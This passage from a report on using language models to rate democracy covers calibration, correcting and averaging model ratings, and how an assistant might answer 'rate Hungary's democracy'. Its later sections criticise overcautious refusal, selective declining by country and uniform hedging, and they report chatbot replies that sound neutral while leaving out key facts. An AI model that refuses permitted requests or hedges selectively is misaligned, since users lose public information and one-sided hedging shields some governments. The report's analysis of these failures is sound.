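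The comparison did not control for the index score. The program's scores correlated with the index at only 0.74. If right-wing governments had higher index scores on average, this imperfect correlation alone could have made the program appear harsher on them. The test also treated each year in the same country as an independent case, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Comparing the model with a second index can help show whether a slant comes from the model or from the first index. Suppose that, after all scores are converted to a range of 0 to 100, a model favours left-wing governments by 4 points compared with V-Dem but by only 1 point compared with Freedom House. Freedom House must then be 3 points more favourable to the left than V-Dem is. This disagreement between the indices accounts for most of the model's apparent slant, so the researcher can't attribute all 4 points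 to the model. If the model instead favoured the left by 4 points compared with both indices, a slant in the model would be more likely, though the two sets of experts might still share a slant, much as critics suspect they share a pessimism about democracy.

Observable facts provide a check that depends less on opinion. They include how many journalists are in prison, whether the government has banned opposition parties or shut down the internet, and whether incumbents ever lose elections. Researchers should choose the facts before seeing the results, then compare left-wing and right-wing governments with similar index scores. If the left-wing governments imprison more journalists, the index may be too lenient towards them, and a model that rates them lower may be more accurate.

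Such facts can also mislead, because a government that has frightened its journalists into silence may have none in prison, and reports of arrests are less complete where the press is weakest. Several different facts that support the same conclusion are therefore better evidence than any one count. They are most useful for comparing countries with similar levels of repression and similar news coverage, where differences in reporting are less likely to explain the result.

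## Estimating uncertainty and combining raters

When a model rates a country's courts 2 out of 4, that rating may be nearly certain, or 3 may have been almost as likely. Researchers need to know which, because the least certain ratings are the most worth checking. They can also reduce some errors by correcting a model's ratings or averaging the ratings of several models, but averaging helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

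### Four signs of uncertainty

Token probabilities are the most direct sign of a model's uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.55 for level 2 and 0.40 for level 3, for example, indicate uncertainty between those two levels. Some providers don't return token probabilities at all, or don't return them when a model reasons before answering. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that with an open model, researchers can calculate them even when the model reasons first.

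Repeated answers can stand in for missing probabilities: fourteen 2s and six 3s in 20 replies suggest roughly 0.7 and 0.3.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence, or to give a range with a 68% chance of containing the right score. Any service allows this, but the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite one experiment in which the confidence stated by GPT-4 and early Claude models was often more accurate than confidence estimated from how often the same answer came up when the question was repeated. In another experiment they cite, reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers.

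The fourth sign of uncertainty is disagreement between models, though part of it only reflects how strict each model is. GPT-4o's ratings on V-Dem's indicators average 0.78 levels below Llama's, so the two will disagree about many countries that are not especially hard to rate. Subtracting each model's average rating before comparing them removes this constant gap and needs no benchmark.

Songhori avoided the problem by comparing changes from one decade to the next. Agreement between the four models ranged from 0.34 for Lebanon's civil society to 0.83 for Chile's, on a coefficient where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Songhori suggests treating low agreement as a sign that a case is contested. High agreement is weaker evidence that a rating is right. For Chile, where the models agreed most, the changes in Claude's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with V-Dem's.

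### Measuring confidence calibration

A model's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% probability match the benchmark about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, researchers group the answers by probability, find the gap between the average probability and the share of matches in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

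Suppose a model rates ten countries and matches the experts' level on five of them:

| Model's probability for its answer | Answers | Matches | Share of matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, 5 right and 5 wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in 16 pairs and ties in 7, so AUROC is (16 + 3.5)/25 = 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

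A model can do well on ECE and poorly on AUROC. If it gave all ten answers a probability of 0.5, its probabilities would be right on average, because half of the answers match, and its ECE would be 0. But its AUROC would be only 0.5, and the identical probabilities would not help anyone decide which countries to check.

### How well calibrated models are on V-Dem's indicators

Denney and DiGiuseppe report both measures for the 53 V-Dem indicators in an appendix. An answer counts as right if it matches V-Dem's whole-number code.

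| Model | Answers matching V-Dem | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 0.057 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 0.152 | 0.673 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 0.390 | 0.612 |

Luna gave its chosen level an average probability of 0.91 but matched V-Dem only 52% of the time. It gave that level a probability above 0.99 on 52% of the questions. OpenAI's limit of five tokens per position doesn't explain this overconfidence, because those five held almost all the probability. JEV's probabilities were far more realistic. Its AUROC was clearly higher than Luna's but only 0.019 higher than Qwen's (95% interval 0.005 to 0.032).

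Even a perfectly informed rater should rarely be 99% sure of matching V-Dem's code, because V-Dem calculates the code as the level a typical expert would choose, and a country near the boundary between two levels could have received either.

The results differ on tasks in which the models read a text, so the V-Dem figures are a poor guide to those tasks, and vice versa. When each question was asked once, Luna had a higher ECE than JEV on each of eight reading tasks, such as judging whether a tweet was about content moderation. But Qwen did better than JEV on all four tasks that compared pairs of texts. On another reading task, classifying terrorist attacks, Luna wrote its probabilities in its reply and was better calibrated than JEV. Asking Luna to state its confidence might therefore help with country ratings too, but Denney and DiGiuseppe did not test that.

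Researchers can often fix overconfidence with a temperature adjustment. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so they add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. They choose the T that works best on some countries and test it on others. The adjustment never changes which level is most likely, so it makes the model's confidence more accurate without correcting any wrong ratings. It also can't help when the service returns a probability of exactly 1, which remains 1 for any T.

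### Why repeating a prompt can mislead

A model's repeated answers can agree closely on the wrong level. Suppose V-Dem scores a country at 2.0, and a model answers 3 in 90 of 100 runs and 2 in the other 10. The average is 2.9, with a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. The usual 95% confidence interval is 2.84 to 2.96, which is narrow but almost a whole level too high. Another 900 runs would narrow the interval further but leave it centered near 2.9.

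A model's answers can be much more consistent than accurate. When Denney and DiGiuseppe ran JEV four times on the content-moderation tweets from 2021, it gave the same answer every time for 97.9% of them, but a single run matched trained annotators on only 89.0%. On a later set of tweets, agreement with annotators was 76.2%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in two answers from the same model for rough estimates of quantities. If the errors in every pair of n answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. At the measured correlation, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent answers.

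V-Dem guards against the same error with human experts, who often judge a whole period at once. Pemstein and colleagues explain that counting each year separately would make the experts appear remarkably reliable and the intervals too narrow. The measurement model therefore treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation.

### Comparing a model's range with V-Dem's interval

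V-Dem's 68% interval reflects the answers of several experts, while a model's token probabilities describe only that one model's possible answers. A model's range can therefore be narrower than the expert panel's even if the model is no more accurate.

To compare the model's rating with V-Dem's estimate, a researcher can divide the gap between them by their combined uncertainty. Suppose V-Dem's estimate is 2.4 with an interval of 2.0 to 2.8, and the model's weighted mean is 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we treat half the width of V-Dem's interval as its standard deviation, the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the gap of 0.6 is 1.2 times that. If both uncertainties are accurate and the errors are unrelated, about 68% of gaps should be smaller than their combined uncertainty. A much lower share would suggest that the model's standard deviations are too small or that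 its ratings are consistently too low or too high. The method is unreliable near the ends of the scale, where V-Dem's intervals become lopsided.

The researcher should also check whether the model is less certain about countries that experts disagree about. Neither V-Dem study makes these comparisons, although V-Dem publishes the intervals.

### Correcting one model

If a model is consistently harsh, a researcher can estimate by how much on some countries and correct its ratings of others:

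1. Split the countries at random into a fitting group and a test group.
2. In the fitting group, find the straight line that best predicts the benchmark score from the model's rating: corrected rating = a + b × rating. The offset a and the slope b belong to that model version and that prompt.
3. Apply the line to the test group and compare the average miss before and after.

In the earlier constructed example, Model A rated countries P, R and T at 70, 46 and 20, while their index scores were 90, 60 and 30. The best-fitting line for these three is 5.6 + 1.2 × rating. This line converts the model's ratings of Q and S, which were not used to fit it, from 60 and 34 to 77.6 and 46.4. Their index scores are 75 and 45, so the average error for these two falls from 13 points to 2.

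Real ratings are much noisier, so the slope will pull the corrected ratings towards the average. Neighbouring countries often have similar politics, so holding out a whole region is a harder test than holding out random countries. With 171 countries, a researcher can fit a separate line for each V-Dem indicator. Separate lines could improve the estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses within a country, which a single offset for all indicators cannot do.

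Correcting a model's ratings fits them to the experts' standard, so their average level is no longer independent evidence of whether the experts are too harsh or too lenient. The corrected ratings can still fill gaps in an index.

### Averaging several models

When Weidmann and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's and Llama's ratings, the mean difference from V-Dem fell to about 0.1 levels, and it stayed there even for countries on which the experts disagreed. It fell because the two models' mean differences have opposite signs, −0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.50 for Llama, and so average to +0.11.

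Averaging cannot do this when all the models err in the same direction. The table adds the three newer models that Denney and DiGiuseppe tested on V-Dem and the six that answered the RSF questionnaire on press freedom.

| Models | Separate mean differences | Difference after averaging | Smallest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, V-Dem (levels) | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
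| JEV, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, V-Dem (levels) | −0.16, −0.09, −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Six press-freedom models, RSF (points out of 100) | −5.6 to −16.8 | −14.0 | −5.6 |

In both of the last two groups, the average is further from the experts' ratings than the best single model is. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies, so Weidmann and colleagues advise measuring each model's tendency before combining models. This requires benchmark scores, which also let the researcher correct each model separately instead of relying on opposite errors to cancel out.

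After the correction, averaging models can still reduce the errors that differ between them, but averaging GPT-4o and Llama helped little. Denney and DiGiuseppe report a within-country correlation with V-Dem of 0.64 for the average and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone.

Averaging ratings from several models reduces error less when the models make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error* found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors, so one answer from each of 30 such models would be worth only 1.65 independent answers. At that correlation, averaging six equally good models shrinks the typical error by 19%, and no number of models could shrink it by more than 23%. The paper tested small models making numerical estimates, and the correlation may be different for country ratings. Researchers could calculate it from the V-Dem ratings already published.

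Models also tend to make the same mistakes on tests with right and wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Choosing varied models may reduce errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

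It is less clear how to find models that err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics tended to make the same mistakes, whereas *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The first paper also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing weak models with strong ones may reduce the variety of errors. Measuring how errors correlate on benchmark countries is safer than assuming that models from different companies make independent errors.

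### Adding a model to V-Dem's measurement model

V-Dem's measurement model could treat a language model as one more rater, with its own thresholds and its own typical error size, σ. If GPT-4o's thresholds were higher than the experts', the method would estimate the difference and correct for it, without a separate offset. Weidmann and colleagues point out that a language model has an advantage over human experts because it rates every country, so far more of its ratings overlap with those of other raters.

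V-Dem's method would need two changes to include a language model as a rater. V-Dem assumes that an expert's thresholds resemble those of other experts on the same country, but a language model has no main country. A reasonable substitute would be to assume that its thresholds resemble the worldwide average, with more room for departures from it. V-Dem should also exclude the language model's answers from the average of raw answers that it uses as the starting point for each country's estimate, or the model's strictness would affect that starting point.

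A harder problem is that the measurement model assumes raters make independent errors. Suppose five experts perceive a country at 1.0, where V-Dem's method also starts. Ten language models share a mistaken belief about this country and perceive it at 0.4. If every rater has σ = 1 and the thresholds are known, the estimate is the average of the starting value and the 15 perceptions:

(1.0 + 5 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.4)/16 = 0.63.

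The estimate's standard deviation falls from 1/√6 = 0.41 with the six experts alone to 1/√16 = 0.25 with the ten models added, so the estimate appears more certain even though it has become worse. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, the ten models would be equivalent to only about 1.6 independent raters. Weighting them accordingly would give an estimate of 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.36.

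The measurement model would make this worse, because it treats raters as reliable when their answers fit the estimated scores, and ten similar language models would pull those scores towards their own answers. The language models could then receive more weight than experts who were right. Separate thresholds for each rater don't solve this, because they correct a general tendency to rate high or low, but not a false belief about one country. They wouldn't correct home bias either, since a rater's thresholds are the same for every country.

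A cautious design would combine all the language models into one rater, or add a term for the error they share. V-Dem could also use the models' ratings only to estimate how experts' thresholds compare across countries, much as it now does with lateral coders' ratings. These designs follow from how the measurement model works, but they are untested with language models.

### What model ratings can be used for

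Research on cheaper human raters offers a partial parallel. *Experts, Coders, and Crowds* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, trained coders and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, on tasks that varied in how complex the information was and how easily workers could find and verify it. Crowdworkers could replace trained coders for looking up fairly simple information. There was little evidence that they could replace experts, who have to both find information and weigh it to reach a judgement. An earlier version of the paper found that crowdworkers could cost more than experts in studies of many countries, and that there were too few of them to repeat the work reliably.

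Neither practical objection applies to language models, which are cheap and always available. The difference between finding facts and judging them may still matter, but perhaps in a different way. In El Salvador and Niger, GPT-4o and Llama were no more accurate on indicators with easily available information than on the rest. Evidence about crowdworkers therefore isn't enough to determine what language models can do.

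The evidence best supports using a model's rating as a first draft that an expert checks. About nine in ten answers from the better models are within one level of V-Dem's, but only about half match exactly. Songhori recommends using language models for a first pass over many countries and having experts concentrate on the contested cases. Ideally, the expert would record their own rating before seeing the model's, so that the draft does not influence them.

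Flagging cases for review is also reasonable, although a model's confidence is only a moderate guide to its errors. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, JEV's AUROC of 0.692 implies that checking the least certain half of its answers would find about 65% of the mismatches with V-Dem, compared with 50% for a random half. Roughly a third of the unchecked answers would still differ from V-Dem's code.

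Another approach is to flag large disagreements between the model and the experts. JEV differed from V-Dem by more than one level in about 720 of the 9,041 codes (8%), few enough for staff to examine. V-Dem already runs a similar check on its experts, comparing each one's latest ratings with those expected from the expert's past behaviour and from colleagues' answers. A flag would be a reason to recheck the evidence, since either the model or the experts could be wrong.

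## Whether an assistant should give a rating, hedge, decline or cite a source

Most people who ask a chatbot to rate a country see a single reply, without the repeated runs and corrections that a researcher can use. Suppose someone writes, "Rate democracy in Hungary from 0 to 10." The assistant could give a bare number, a number with reasons and a range, published scores, published scores plus its own view, or a refusal. Hungary is a difficult example because its ratings conflict across indices and its government changed in 2026.

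### Hungary's published scores

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists V-Dem's scores for 2025. Hungary scores 0.32 on the Liberal Democracy Index, ranking 94th of 179 countries, and 0.42 on the Electoral Democracy Index, ranking 99th. The electoral index covers elections and the freedoms that surround them, and the liberal index adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Freedom House's *Hungary* gives the country 65 out of 100, the same as a year earlier, and rates it Partly Free.

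| Measure | Score | Converted to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy, 2025 | 0.32 out of 1 | 3.2 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy, 2025 | 0.42 out of 1 | 4.2 |
| Freedom House, *Freedom in the World* | 65 out of 100 | 6.5 |

A person used to school marks may misread a converted score of 3.2 out of 10 as a clear failure, but the average country scored only 0.37 on the liberal index and 0.48 on the electoral one. Hungary is somewhat below average on both.

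None of these scores reflects Hungary's April 2026 election, in which Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister since 2010. RSF called the result the first opportunity in 16 years to break the deadlock on press freedom, according to Telex's *RSF* (2026).

The five replies might look like this:

| Reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Bare number | "4." |
| Number with reasons and a range | "About 4, probably between 3 and 5. Opposition parties compete in elections, but the Orbán government weakened independent institutions." |
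| Published scores | "V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index gives 0.32 out of 1 for 2025. Freedom House gives 65 out of 100." |
| Published scores plus the model's view | The same two scores, then: "Both predate the change of government. My own estimate for today is 5, with low confidence." |
| Refusal | "Democracy is too complex for a single number, so I don't rate countries." |

### A number, with or without reasons

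When a user asks for a rating of Hungary's democracy, a bare number gives them what they asked for. They can put it in a spreadsheet or compare it with the same model's number for Poland. It also commits the assistant to an answer that others can check. A paragraph about Hungary's "complex democratic landscape" would fit almost any score, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

But a reader can't tell from a 4 which definition of democracy the model used. It is close to V-Dem's electoral score, a little above the liberal score and far below Freedom House's. Even with V-Dem's figures, a model could combine them differently than V-Dem does. V-Dem builds its liberal index from the electoral index, which is 0.42 here, and a liberal component, which is 0.67. A plain average of the two would be about 0.55, but V-Dem's rule produces 0.32. The same figures could therefore lead to a rating of 3 or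 a rating of 5 or 6.

Giving reasons for a rating shows readers part of the definition of democracy behind it. For Hungary in 2025, an assistant could mention that constitutional amendments banned public LGBT events, or that parliament considered a bill to let the government dissolve organisations it designated a threat to the country's sovereignty. *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026) describes both. Readers can then discount the ban on LGBT events if their own definition covers only competitive elections and not equal civil liberties.

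A user can check whether the reasons a model gives for a rating are true, but not whether they produced the rating. When researchers gave models false dates, the models' written forecasts seldom mentioned the information from after those dates that had evidently influenced the forecasts. Likewise, a model could list true facts about Hungary alongside a rating that came from an index it only partly remembered.

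A range such as "between 3 and 5" is also ambiguous, because it could reflect uncertainty under one definition or differences between definitions. V-Dem reports a standard deviation of 0.039 for Hungary's liberal score, which gives a range of about 2.8 to 3.6 on the 0–10 scale under V-Dem's definition. The gap between V-Dem's 3.2 and Freedom House's 6.5 comes more from what the two indices measure and how they build their scales, so better information about Hungary would not close it. A useful reply names the definition first and then gives a range for it. If the model supplies its own range, the user also depends on how well calibrated the model's confidence is, which differed greatly between models in the V-Dem test.

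### Published scores

If an assistant quotes a rating from an index, the user can check it, but a model's own rating has no published method or named panel behind it. In the V-Dem test, GPT-6 Luna's ratings on individual indicators were off by the equivalent of at least 1.4 points out of 10 on average, though such errors would partly cancel in an overall score.

Quoting an index also means adopting its assumptions. Hungary's media authority, the NMHH, objected that a Freedom House report did not identify who had assessed each country and that only one Hungarian expert was among the contributors, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarian Media Authority Criticizes Freedom House Report on Press Freedom in Hungary*. The NMHH also called the 0–4 scale for media independence too narrow, saying that Hungary received the same score as countries where journalists face physical violence.

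The NMHH regulates the media whose independence is in question, so it has an interest in the result. Its criticism of the scale still has some merit, because five levels can't separate every kind of pressure on journalists, and a government can silence the press with or without violence. The criticism matters less for the overall score, which combines 25 questions. An assistant that quotes only the total can't convey any of this, but it can link to the method.

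V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to present its data. In a commentary printed in the *Democracy Report*, four of the project's five principal investigators stand by the data but criticise the report for inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty. They also call the boundaries between its regime categories arbitrary. An assistant that repeats a category such as "electoral autocracy" therefore passes on a more disputable claim than one that quotes the score and its uncertainty range.

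The choice of index also affects the answer. An assistant could make Hungary look bad by citing only V-Dem, or fairly free by citing only Freedom House, without stating anything false. It could also cite the harsher index for one country and the milder one for another. Using the same indices for every country prevents that.

An assistant can cite a real figure but misreport what it measures. Freedom House gives Hungary 65 out of 100 for overall freedom and 69 out of 100 for internet freedom, and labels both Partly Free. *Hungary 2026* (2026), from CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, gives 75%, but this measures risk, so a higher figure is worse. RSF ranks Hungary 74th. An assistant that converted these figures to scores out of 10 would get 6.5, 6.9, 7.5 and 7.4, which would make Hungary look consistently free.

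Dates cause similar errors. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Hungary* (2026) covers February 2023 to January 2025, not 2026. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year and corrects earlier scores, so an assistant quoting a score should give the edition as well as the year. Such mistakes are more likely when a model quotes from memory. In one test, GPT-4o-mini missed the scores of another V-Dem index by an average of 0.12. An error of that size could turn Hungary's 0.32 into 0.44. With web search, the assistant can link to the page so that the user can at least see which number it took.

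### Adding the model's own view

An assistant has an unusually good reason to add its own view to the published scores for Hungary, because those scores describe the last year of a government that has since lost power. Someone who asks about Hungary today wants to know whether the election changed anything, and V-Dem will not score 2026 until the year is over.

Orbán's defeat may also be evidence that elections under his government were more competitive than the earlier electoral score of 0.42 suggests. But an opposition can win an unfair election if enough voters want a change, and the index measures how fair the elections were. An assistant that explains this disagreement tells the user more than one that only gives the score.

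Turning the argument into a number is harder. Magyar's victory shows that power can change hands, but it does not by itself make courts independent or change who owns the newspapers. V-Dem's principal investigators warn that people often extrapolate from current trends and read too much into them. A model whose training data ended before April 2026 would rate the old government unless it searched the web. If an assistant gives its view straight after two published scores, that view is unlikely to be independent of them, so the user should not count it as a third opinion.

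Telling most users which parts of the score the election is likely to raise or lower would be more useful than giving them a new number. If the assistant does give a new number, it should present that number separately from the published scores and state what evidence from 2026 it used.

### Refusing, and hedging on everything

A company whose chatbot rates countries for hundreds of millions of people could influence a country's reputation more than any index. The chatbot's ratings would come without named experts, a published method or a way to appeal. Declining to rate countries avoids both giving such ratings undue authority and implying that one definition of democracy is correct.

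These are reasons for an assistant not to give its own rating, but they don't justify withholding V-Dem's or Freedom House's. Those scores are public, and a user who gets no answer may not know that they exist. The models are able to answer, since GPT-4o left only 5 of about 9,000 V-Dem questions unanswered. Refusing to rate only some countries is also a kind of bias. An assistant that rates France but declines to rate China because the question is too complex protects the government that restricts criticism more.

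An assistant should answer plainly when asked whether Denmark is more democratic than Hungary, but cautiously when asked to rank Hungary against Benin. Denmark's liberal democracy score from V-Dem is 0.88 and Hungary's is 0.32, each with a standard deviation of 0.039. The gap of 0.56 is about ten times their combined uncertainty of 0.055. Benin also scores 0.32, so V-Dem's data give no reason to rank it above or below Hungary. Some assistants might hedge equally on every country with a sentence such as "experts disagree about how democratic this country is", which sounds fair because it treats all governments alike but obscures the clear difference between Denmark and Hungary.

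The definition also matters more for some countries than for others. Denmark scores 0.91 on the electoral index and 0.88 on the liberal one, while the Dominican Republic scores 0.74 and 0.50. Whether a user cares about courts and checks on the executive therefore affects the answer much more for the Dominican Republic than for Denmark. An assistant can follow the same rule for every country, such as reporting both scores, and still hedge more on some.

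The indices agree that democracy in Hungary has declined, but they disagree about its level. *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026) reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. Freedom House's *After 20 years global decline these basic freedoms have been hit hardest* records a fall of 28 points out of 100 over two decades. An assistant can therefore state firmly that both indices show a steep decline, but it should be careful about how it rates Hungary now.

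*On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that a model identify which of its claims are empirical and which are value judgements, instead of just presenting "both sides". In the Hungarian case, whether parliament passed a law is an empirical question, while how much weight a definition of democracy should give to independent courts is a value judgement. Expert scores are harder to classify because they also depend on each expert's thresholds, and so combine facts with value judgements.

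### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and not only their specific instructions.

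Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A user who requests a rating has arguably asked for a judgement, so the Spec seems to allow a number. Other parts of the Spec, as summarised in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), favour adding to that number. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, which a range would help it do. Supporting human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves, and a definition with sources would serve that aim.

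Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new one, he writes, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can. For Hungary, that could mean giving both V-Dem scores. But he criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. Rating Hungary is difficult because a direct answer and a careful one look quite different.

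The Spec also tells models to use context, including past conversations, and not to tell people what they want to hear. These instructions could conflict when a user asks for a country rating. If earlier chats show that the user admires Orbán, the assistant might reasonably spend more time on the objections to V-Dem, but it should not raise Hungary's score.

OpenAI argued against refusal in an earlier version of its Model Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec as stating that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". That objection applies to the refusal in the table, but not to an assistant that declines to give its own rating and lists the published ones.

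Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model in a constitution, which it also uses in training. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasises character, while OpenAI's Model Spec mainly sets out principles and rules for action. A rule such as "always give the year of a score" would be easy to test, whereas a model given only a general commitment to honesty would have to infer that a score without a year can mislead.

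Neither document is evidence of what the models do. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. A simple test for country ratings would send the same request about each of the 179 countries in V-Dem and count how often the model gives a number, cites a source or refuses. If refusals were concentrated in a few countries, the developer would know which cases to investigate.

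*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

### How chatbots describe contested politics

The closest evidence on how chatbots actually reply comes from *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study by the Media and Journalism Research Center. It tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics in 15 countries, in English and local languages. The countries did not include Hungary, and the prompts asked for short descriptions, not ratings. One group of experts wrote a reference paragraph on each topic. A second group used it as a guide and scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

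The chatbots generally sounded neutral, with country averages for neutrality ranging from about 3.75 to 4.69. Scores for balance, meaning whether a reply included the relevant sides and facts, were often lower, at 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for France and India. On French secularism, for instance, many replies described the constitutional principle and mentioned disputes over headscarves but left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that the disputes were about.

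Replies about elections in Egypt and Saudi Arabia had a similar weakness. Most chatbots described the formal institutions correctly, including the dominance of Egypt's presidency, but were less consistent about how the Egyptian government keeps elections uncompetitive, for example by disqualifying candidates and imprisoning challengers. A user would need those details to judge whether a low democracy score was fair. A reply can therefore be neutral in tone and still leave out the main reasons for a rating.

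The study's overall score can hide the gap between a neutral tone and complete information, because it is a plain average of the four parts. A reply with 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 3 for factuality and 3 for balance would get 4.0, close to ChatGPT's overall average of 4.10. Grok had the highest average, at 4.59, and Meta AI the lowest, at 3.63. These rankings are out of date, since companies have replaced the models, and a different panel of experts might have scored balance differently. The gap is more likely to last, because it appeared across many countries and chatbots.

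### Having experts check the reply

In a more cautious pilot by Maerz and Weidmann, V-Dem's experts check the references behind a model's provisional codes. The pilot concentrates on influential indicators that depend on events such as arrests or new laws, which leave records that a model can find and an expert can confirm. Self-censorship would be harder to code this way, because its main effect is that articles do not appear.

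Maerz and Weidmann plan to check the provisional codes against those of V-Dem's human experts, but they do not seem to have published any results yet. Since the version 16 scores are already online, a convincing test would have to block access to V-Dem's data and to articles that quote it. The later experiment with version 17 would avoid that problem.

An ordinary user can't call on a panel of experts, but an assistant can borrow the design by putting checkable evidence first and treating its own number as provisional. For Hungary, such a reply might read:

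> V-Dem scored Hungary 0.32 out of 1 for liberal democracy in 2025, with a range of about 0.28 to 0.36. That is roughly 3 out of 10, slightly below the average for all countries. Its score for electoral democracy alone was 0.42. Freedom House, which measures political rights and civil liberties, gives Hungary 65 out of 100. Both sources show a steep decline since the 2000s. Neither rating covers the April 2026 election, in which Viktor Orbán lost power.

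If a user wants only a number, the assistant could give a much shorter reply: "About 3, using V-Dem's liberal democracy score for 2025." This is nearly as direct as "3", and it includes the definition, source and year.

### A checklist for judging a reply

- **Definition.** Does the reply state what it means by democracy, corruption or press freedom? For Hungary, including checks on the executive lowers V-Dem's score from 0.42 to 0.32.
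- **Source.** Does it name the publisher and the exact index, and does the number appear there? Check whether it is a score or a rank, and whether higher is better.
- **Year.** Does it give the year that the score describes, not just the year of publication? Look for major events since then, such as an election or a coup.
- **Range.** Does it give a margin of error, and is it clear whether the margin comes from the index or from the model?
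- **Disagreement between indices.** Does it mention a second index if that would change the answer? If the indices agree on a trend, the reply should state the trend plainly.
- **Same treatment across countries.** Ask the same question about a close ally of the developer's home country, a rival and a small country that is seldom in the news. The scores and the amount of hedging may differ, but the assistant should use the same indices and the same rule for when to decline.
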